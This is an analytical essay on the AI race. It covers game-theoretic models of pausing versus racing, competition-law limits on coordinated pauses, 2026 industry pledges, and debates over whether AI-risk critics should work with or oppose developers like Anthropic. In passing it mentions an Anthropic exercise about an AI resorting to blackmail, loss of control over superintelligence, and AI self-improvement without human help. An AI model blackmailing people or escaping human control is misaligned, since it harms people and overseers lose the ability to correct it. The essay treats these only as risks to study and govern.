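In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. For each state, winning and keeping control of its system is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. A winner that paused never loses control, while one that raced does so 15 per cent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning.

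Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1

B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. It equals 0.15/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would require. When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the formulas give the following thresholds for C.

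| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 95% | any loss | any loss | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Suppose both states think losing control would be five times as bad as winning safely would be good. If neither has a lead, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers a joint pause to every other outcome but will race if it expects the other to race. If one state leads and has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will pause whatever the other does, and the other will then prefer to pause too.

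A very large lead can have a worse result. If C is 3 and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the leader pauses but the laggard races. This raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 3 per cent. The laggard has little to lose by racing, since it gets nothing if the leader wins. Sharing the benefits would give it more to lose. With no lead, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9.

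The model's "pause" is milder than the moratorium it is meant to represent. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, and the leader is as likely to win as if both had raced. This resembles very careful development more than a ban. A leader would find a ban harder to accept because nobody would win.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which determines both how dangerous racing is and how much it helps. If racing helped just as much but carried a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds with no lead would be 6.8 and 32. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming a single decision by only two states that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

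They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government's estimate of C has passed the relevant threshold. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

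### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In Tan's model, by contrast, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays I. With probability π, its system is safe, and it receives most of a prize V while the other player receives a share S. If the system is unsafe, both lose D.

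- Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If π is 0.8, I is 1 and the loser gets nothing, each player wants to deploy first whenever the prize exceeds 1.25. But if D is 10, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising D to 100 extends the region to 26.25 but does not deter any player from deploying.

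The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back prevents nothing. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses might still win, and the world is safer if it does. Tan describes a race near its end, when one side's restraint may come too late to influence the other. Rivals who are relying on the danger itself to motivate an agreement should therefore reach one earlier.

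The race gets worse when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 per cent, the smallest prize for which it would deploy falls from 1.25 to 0.63 when D is 10. When D is 20, it would deploy first even for no prize. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore race hardest, which Tan compares to the unilateralist's curse.

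Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage or guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. When D is 10, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would eliminate the suicide region. The players would need to trust the winner to share the prize, which would be difficult if winning brings the military dominance that Tan assumes.

### Securing a lead before cooperating

Another approach is to cooperate with allies and race against everyone else. Katzke and Futerman describe the view that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence first and use its advantage to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states. They cite 2024 versions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Supporters of this view think a race is inevitable and that trying to cooperate with China may be dangerously naive.

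Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Only extremely rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and developers are most likely to lose control of the system when progress is rapid. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

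They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table mistakenly swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even quite unreliable verification would be enough.

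The 11 per cent figure depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, a state would need to be 86 per cent confident. People who want the coalition to race presumably assume a value closer to −50, and nothing in the payoff table rules that out.

The moratorium model suggests that a lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the loss at which the laggard will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.9. A coalition that gets far ahead may therefore end up pausing alone. It would do better to negotiate while the laggard still has a reasonable chance of winning, or to promise the laggard a larger share of the benefits.

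### Deals between pairs of developers

Rivals could also begin with deals that benefit them commercially. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an independent matchmaker that arranges for pairs of developers to share computing power, data or research results. The matchmaker charges a fee and spends it on safety research. ("Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities by the harm they do to others.)

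Suppose two developers are worth 100 each and a deal would increase their combined value by 20. If finding compatible assets, drafting contracts and checking compliance would cost them 25, they won't make the deal themselves. A matchmaker that did this work for a fee of 8 would leave each developer 6 better off.

The deal also speeds up the race, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage from this acceleration. For example, suppose deployment is five years away, the developers' value grows by 50 per cent a year, and the chance of a safe system after t years of research is 1 − e^(−0.2t). By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings deployment forward by about 0.4 years and raises the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If a catastrophe would do 200 in damage, the fee should be about 6.

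If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the fee should be about 29, which is more than the 20 the developers would gain, so they would refuse the deal. In this example, no deal of any size is worth its fee once a catastrophe would cost more than about 3.4 times the developers' combined value. A global catastrophe could easily cost more than that. A fee low enough to attract developers may not cover the danger their deals add, although Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation far exceed any reasonable fee.

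Developers who have met through the matchmaker might also make their next deal without it. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this. In the example with a fee of 8, avoiding the fee once saves each developer 4, while an excluded developer loses 6 on every later deal it misses. The threat of exclusion should work while both developers expect many more deals, but a developer that thinks it is about to win the race has little to lose from being excluded.

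Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually eliminate Tan's suicide region if the research it paid for improved safety without making AI more capable. When safety research starts out slow, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 30 per cent, so the scheme has to start early. If too much of the research also improves capabilities, the fund can never eliminate the region, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. Interpretability research, which studies how AI systems work internally, may improve both safety and capabilities.

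Governments may stay out of the scheme. Kapelko thinks this matters less than it seems, because the American and Chinese programmes would not cooperate with each other anyway. But they would still be racing, and Kapelko concedes that an outsider with vast resources might be ready to deploy first.

### What competition law allows

The companies that would have to agree on a pause in AI development are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and do so without considering the benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

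In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pausing. When a company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company stops developing it and the others stop similar work. They resume once they have adequate precautions in place. The pause could legally count as a restriction of output, and the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange it.

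| Version | What companies do | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with one another | Considerable; courts may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause when told | Uncertain; the rule of reason might apply |
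| Legal requirement | They obey a law or regulation | None |

The safest version without a new law therefore gives a company the least assurance about its rivals. A legal requirement would provide that assurance and would also bind domestic rivals that refused to sign an agreement, though it might not apply to foreign ones.

A later article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), suggests changes to American law. A statute on joint research already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many collaborations, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance.

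Uncertainty about the law may discourage even lawful cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared legal scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

### What the companies did in 2026

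In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories asked for the option of slowing down later but did not commit their employers to doing so.

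In September, Amodei called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic. Altman quickly endorsed the idea. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that both men thought AI development needed to slow down, but that putting this into practice would be harder. Matching public pledges resemble a voluntary pause, in which each company acts alone and hopes the other will follow.

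Evaluators could increase trust, since a rival would no longer have to take a company's word about its precautions. Whether they do depends on what they can see and whom they can tell. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unclear in October who would fund them, how much access they would have and whom they would report to.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whichever account is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

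On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team verify its safeguards, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the companies, points out that the accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and claims that every signatory already had such controls. If so, signing required the companies to change almost nothing and is weak evidence that they would accept more burdensome restraints.

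The post also accuses the companies of using safety rules to shut out competitors. The accord suggests that its measures might later become law, which would force smaller developers to build structures that the signatories already have. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar accusation. A rule can protect large companies and still reduce the danger, so the accusation does not settle whether the rule is good. It does mean that the companies' support for a rule is more informative when the rule would restrict them. OpenAI's decision to drop its opposition to California's AI safety bills might be an example, depending on what the bills would require it to change.

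### Pausing while an outsider races

None of these pledges binds a developer or state that refuses to take part. Those that pause therefore need to verify one another's conduct and know how quickly the outsider is catching up.

In a hypothetical example, the members of an agreement are 12 months ahead of an outsider. They want to resume work while they are still 4 months ahead, and their information about the outsider is 2 months old. If they stop completely and the outsider advances at the members' previous pace, they can pause for 6 months. They could pause for longer if they had more recent information or slowed the outsider, for instance by restricting its supply of chips. If the outsider stole one of the members' models, the pause might have to end immediately.

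Katzke and Futerman think states could detect a superintelligence project fairly easily, because it would need enormous data centres visible from outside. Whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. They admit detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes them. Keeping the largest training centres separate from military computers would reduce this problem. Inspectors could also report only whether a member had complied.

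It is less clear whether rivals should know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Tan warns that although verification slows a race during development, it can destabilise the final stage, when one side is close to deploying. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect a moratorium to be easier when states are unsure of their relative positions. Kapelko disagrees, arguing that if everyone could see that safety research had advanced far enough, they could all stand down together, though this works only if the research has advanced that far.

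The members also have to decide who can end the pause. If any member can end it alone, the one most alarmed by the outsider decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a majority vote would make a mistaken restart much less likely.

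## Whether critics of AI development should work with developers

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also have to decide how to treat the companies building it. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that they should not be as hostile to AI developers as environmentalists are to oil companies. He compared the situation in AI to an oil industry in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest developers.

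### The case for cooperation in 2022

Alexander argued mainly that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had second thoughts or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever safety measures researchers had worked out by then, even at some expense, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander made up the dates and acknowledged that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

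Regulation could slow every American company at once, but it would not bind China, which he imagined building superintelligence in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard to reach, but conceded that making superintelligence safe might be even harder.

Critics would also lose what they gained from cooperating. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the latest models, and were listening to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or positive about safety work, but a campaign against their field might make them see supporters of safety work as hostile opponents of the field.

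Alexander was open to some kinds of pressure. He suggested a coalition with labour unions and civil libertarians to slow the whole field, and rules on data ownership that would make training harder. He was even willing to accept regulations that let only three big companies do the research, provided they did it slowly. None of these measures singles out the most careful developer, so his argument is much stronger against shaming particular companies than against rules that bind all of them.

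### What has changed since

Alexander now expects powerful AI sooner than his invented dates might suggest. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034. Doing those jobs requires less capability than superintelligence, but this forecast leaves less time to persuade companies gradually.

Critics have less financial influence over AI developers than they might once have had. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that had long worried about AI. On 19 November 2026 the company went public in what Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) called the largest stock market debut on record. It can now raise money from people who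 have never thought about AI safety. One of its first investors maintains that it always could, because venture capitalists would have funded it if he had refused.

A critic who gains access to a company may lose some freedom to say what they learn there, and developers' goodwill has not always proved dependable. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders describes his three years on OpenAI's safety teams. When he resigned, the company asked him and others to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. It kept these agreements secret from current employees and began to withdraw them only after they became public.

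In June 2026 the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, almost at once, and they were still offline a week later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, reports that the stated reason was Fable's ability to find security flaws when a user asked it to fix code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the same flaws. The order therefore stopped one developer from selling something its rival could still sell. It shows that governments have the power to slow AI, but also that they may use it unevenly, as Alexander feared.

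### The case against the most careful company

Holly Elmore, who campaigns with PauseAI US for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, thinks critics should oppose Anthropic at least as strongly as its rivals. She argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does the same harm as any company trying to build superintelligence. She adds that its reputation for responsibility does further harm by protecting reckless companies and making regulation harder to pass, because many people feel they cannot oppose an industry unless all of it is bad.

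She adds that sparing Anthropic would help it win, because it would be the only one left if campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind. She also thinks Anthropic's reasoning has given the whole industry an excuse, since any developer can claim that someone worse would otherwise take its place.

The claim that a careful company shields a reckless industry is plausible, but Elmore cites no measurement of the effect. Researchers could test it much as they have tested the radical flank effect, by asking people how strictly they would regulate AI after reading about a careful developer or a careless one. The effect might even be the opposite, because opponents can cite a developer's warnings about its own product. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI. According to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving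 Itself*, an organiser, Michaël Trazzi, supported his warning of human extinction by noting that the companies' own chief executives say the risk is real.

Other critics, writing since 2025, argue from history that support for safety-minded developers legitimised the race. Before founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. For GPT-3, he pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. In 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on how language models improve with size, which helped draw competitors towards the same approach.

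The group had three justifications: somebody else would soon build such models anyway, a lead would provide time to make them safe, and steady growth would avoid a sudden jump later, when somebody finally used all the available computing power. The critics reply that Google held back from a similar effort until ChatGPT appeared, so progress at that speed was not inevitable. They conclude that engineers and donors who backed the group because it cared about safety were supplying talent and respectability to a race they would otherwise have resisted.

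Estimates of how much the group accelerated AI are guesswork. The critics estimate that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. One defender of Anthropic argues that if everyone worried about AI refused to build it, the main effect would be to leave the field to people who worry less, and any slowdown would be secondary. An employee who joined the company in 2021 says many of the critics' factual claims are wrong but gives no detailed rebuttal. Amodei has told *Time* that Anthropic does not claim to be the good guys among bad ones, and wants to draw the whole industry towards a position where every company can be good.

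### What the documents support

Elmore accuses Anthropic of twice dropping its voluntary safety commitments because it wanted to violate them. The commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Critics who compared the versions found that later ones omit this promise and that the published list of changes does not mention its removal. The company also removed a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current level, and acknowledged the change only in a later version.

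Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The record therefore supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its commitments, but doesn't establish that it did so in order to break them. Its published reason is the fear of a less careful rival that Alexander described.

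The charge that Anthropic lobbies against regulation is partly right. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to remove penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm, and to hold companies responsible only for "actual catastrophes". According to Anthropic's critics, legislators fully accepted five of its nine requests and partly accepted three. Amodei then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter that did not formally support the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Elmore's claim that the company's private lobbying was much worse rests on what people told her and other critics.

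Some early investors also believed that Amodei had promised not to push the frontier, meaning not to release models more capable than those of competitors. Anthropic held back its first model, trained in spring 2022, but by its own account Claude 3 Opus advanced the frontier in March 2024. No published promise has come to light. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined the accusation in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), when he was about to join the company. He thinks a broken promise would count against trusting Anthropic. He adds that the company had made real sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, and that abandoning a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. He also accepts that Anthropic once had secret agreements forbidding former employees to criticise it, and says this was bad. Anthropic has since ended the practice.

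These findings show that Anthropic is a less reliable partner than its early supporters hoped, but whether opposing it would make the world safer depends on what its competitors would do in its place.

### How much delay would justify a less careful winner

Alexander's question about 2040 and 2044 can be put into numbers, here invented for illustration. Suppose that superintelligence built by the careful leader would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a campaign stops the leader, a less careful rival builds it some years later. Its system would have been riskier at the same date, but safety research continues in the meantime and lowers the risk by a tenth of its current value each year. If R is the rival's risk without the delay and y is the number of years gained, the risk becomes

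R × 0.9^y

Opposing the leader helps if this is below 20 per cent.

| Years gained | Rival's risk starts at 25% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 23.7% | 28.5% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 24.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 12.9% | 17.2% |

Opposing OpenAI is justified only if the resulting delay is longer than about 2.1 years when the rival's risk starts at 25 per cent, 3.8 years when it starts at 30 per cent and 6.6 years when it starts at 40 per cent. Alexander's four-year delay would justify opposing OpenAI if Facebook were 1.5 times as dangerous as OpenAI, but not if it were twice as dangerous. The speed of safety research matters just as much. If research lowered the risk by only 5 per cent a year, the three break-even delays would be 4.4, 7.9 and 13.5 years.

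The delay from stopping a single company may be short. Mowshowitz reports that while Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was the best model still available on one widely used index, with GPT-5.5 only slightly behind. This suggests a gap of months, although an index of today's models is a poor guide to who would build superintelligence first. A campaign that gained only half a year would help only if the rival's risk started below about 21 per cent. If the rival were exactly as careful as the leader, the half-year would lower the risk from 20 per cent to 19.

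Elmore would reject the setup, since she does not accept that Anthropic is safer than the others and wants to stop all of them. She thinks the main benefit of attacking Anthropic is a better chance of rules that bind everyone. Suppose that such rules would cut the risk to 10 per cent, and that if the campaign failed to produce them, it would gain two years but give the lead to a rival whose risk started at 30 per cent. The campaign would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 30 per cent chance of producing the rules. If the rival's risk started at 40 per cent, the chance would need to be more than 55 per cent.

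Alexander and Elmore therefore disagree about two facts that nobody has measured well: how much safer the careful company is, and whether attacking it makes general rules more likely or merely weakens the company most willing to accept them.

### Joining a company while criticising its plans

Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he would join Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, and Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith* lists him as still doing this work. Yet he puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try to build it.

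He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading developer can share credible evidence of danger, set an example in testing and support suitable laws, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. Willison (2026) quotes a remark that lends this some support, in which a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said that an exercise about blackmail by AI was meant to produce something vivid enough to make policymakers take the danger seriously.

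Carlsmith does not think his decision depends on the company's overall effect, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work pushes in a better direction. But he admits that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so anyone relying on this exception should look hard for bias.

Money is one source of bias. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that someone who may have to judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so, and asks why Carlsmith is comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, but concedes that some risk remains. The company's stock market listing could make the problem easier to solve, because employees can sell publicly traded shares once any restrictions on sales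 expire. Whether they sell would be a fair test of how seriously they take the problem.

Another worry is that joining the company signals approval of it. Carlsmith responded by publishing his disagreements before he started. He also secured an agreement that he needs the company's permission only to write about his work there, and he would consider being unable to write freely a strong reason to leave. This protects a well-known writer better than a junior engineer, whose reservations few people would read.

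### One person's choice or everyone's

A critic may accept that Carlsmith does good at Anthropic and still think that people like him should stay away, because many refusals together can have a different effect from one. Suppose a developer has 100 research posts and expects to fill 60 of them with people who worry about AI, but could find only 20 replacements who worry less. If one worried applicant refuses, a replacement takes the post, and the project loses some caution but no speed. If all 60 refuse, 40 posts stay empty and the project slows down.

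Some philosophers think each applicant should reason about the whole group even if its members have made no agreement. Under functional decision theory, for example, a person chooses as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The early investor who thinks venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway accepts this as a fair criticism of his decision to invest. But another critic of the company, who turned down a chance to invest, doubts that the theory applies to people. He thinks they differ so much in their ethics, risk tolerance and beliefs about AI that very few may be making the same decision. He refused for more ordinary reasons, including not wanting to signal approval of the company or become biased in its favour.

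Carlsmith considers the same argument applied to companies. If the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, and stop. He replies that some developers say they will keep going whatever anyone else does. Their choices are not correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic stopping would not be evidence that they would stop too.

This reply is convincing for a company but less so for an individual employee. Safety-minded researchers resemble one another far more than rival companies do. They often read the same essays and take the same career advice, and when a respected colleague joins a company, others may follow for that reason alone. Carlsmith shares the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is accepting this drawback. An applicant who shares the worry can ask how many similar people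 are likely to refuse to join. A refusal achieves little if few others refuse, but if many do, as after a public pledge, joining undermines them.

### Backing a policy, or backing a company on conditions

Critics can also support a company on one issue without supporting its plans. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over the military use of its models, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Anthropic* (2026), a post on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, that people should support the company whatever they thought of the AI industry. In his view, it was refusing to help build autonomous weapons or spy on Americans. Elmore saw the same dispute as a preview of a more powerful Anthropic that could defy an elected government. If she is right that a good reputation protects the company, praising it on one issue may also weaken opposition on others, so supporters like Aaronson should say what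 their praise does not cover.

A critic can also hold the company to its own warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that if the dangers are as urgent as Amodei says, requiring only transparency now and binding rules later is far too slow, and Anthropic should push for stronger laws and stop weakening bills. This criticism uses the sensitivity to shame that worried Alexander, but to press the company to support binding rules rather than to stop. Unlike stopping, supporting such rules doesn't make a company lose ground to its rivals, provided the rules bind them too.

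Saunders proposes conditions for people who decide to help a developer race. They should write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in the rival. They should keep checking how close the rival really is, compare the harm it would do by winning with the danger of racing, and seriously try to negotiate. If the company withholds information from them or ignores their warnings, the safest default is to leave, as he did. A company that stops racing could stay open and work on making its existing models more reliable.

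An employee's conditions for quitting should not depend on a document that the company controls. One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, has said that he would quit over a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. After the company rewrote the policy in 2026, a commenter on an online forum wondered what could still count as a violation, since the company can change the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome. The company could not change an employee's personal list of unacceptable acts, such as training a particular kind of system without outside review.

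Campaigners have used conditions most directly. On 11 July 2026, about 400 people marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *'Stop AI Race'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the organisers demanded only that each chief executive promise to pause frontier model development if every other major developer credibly does the same. No company would have to stop first, so the promise would not give the lead to a less careful rival. The companies had not directly responded, although the campaign points to a January 2026 interview in which DeepMind's Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" to the idea of a collective pause.

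Some protests are less accommodating. More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut, and police arrested four who had blocked the entrance. According to Africanews' *US* (2026), some carried signs calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves without human help. Only a government could impose such a ban on every company.

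Elmore says she heard that Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive". Competition law makes a contract to pause risky, but one company's public statement of what it would do is much less like a contract. A developer determined to race could still prevent the condition from being met. The companies that had made the promise would then lose nothing by it, but no company would slow down. The promise would still show campaigners which company was blocking a pause, so they could pressure that company instead of those that had offered to stop.
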